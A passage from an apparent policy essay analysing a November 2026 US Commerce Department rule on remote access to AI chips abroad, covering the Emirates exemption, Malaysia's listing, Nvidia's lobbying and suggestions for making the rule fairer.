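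The treatment of the Emirates suggests that the US is weighing more than the risk of diversion. The rule requires a licence for chips going there too, but exempts deals involving only preapproved organisations, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS had approved the Emirati government and certain companies in July, citing the country's military partnership with the United States and its promise to prevent diversion. Rewarding an ally makes sense as a way to gain influence, but it doesn't show that the chips are safer in Abu Dhabi than in Singapore.

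Even for someone who cares only about American advantage, the rule is a gamble on timing, the issue Ding raised. It may delay Chinese developers by only a few months while giving Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia. Nvidia lobbied against the rule, arguing that it would backfire, though the company also stood to lose sales.

The people affected by the November rule got more explanation than Fable's users did in June. The department published a 132-page document, allowed 90 days for existing services, and invited comments until 19 January 2027. But the rule took effect on 19 November, before anyone could comment, and a week later Malaysia was still waiting for clarification. Washington has also warned that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Washington could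 make the rule fairer without giving up much by sharing whatever evidence it can with Malaysian investigators, publishing what a country must do to get off the list, and letting local firms with good records report monthly, as American firms do.
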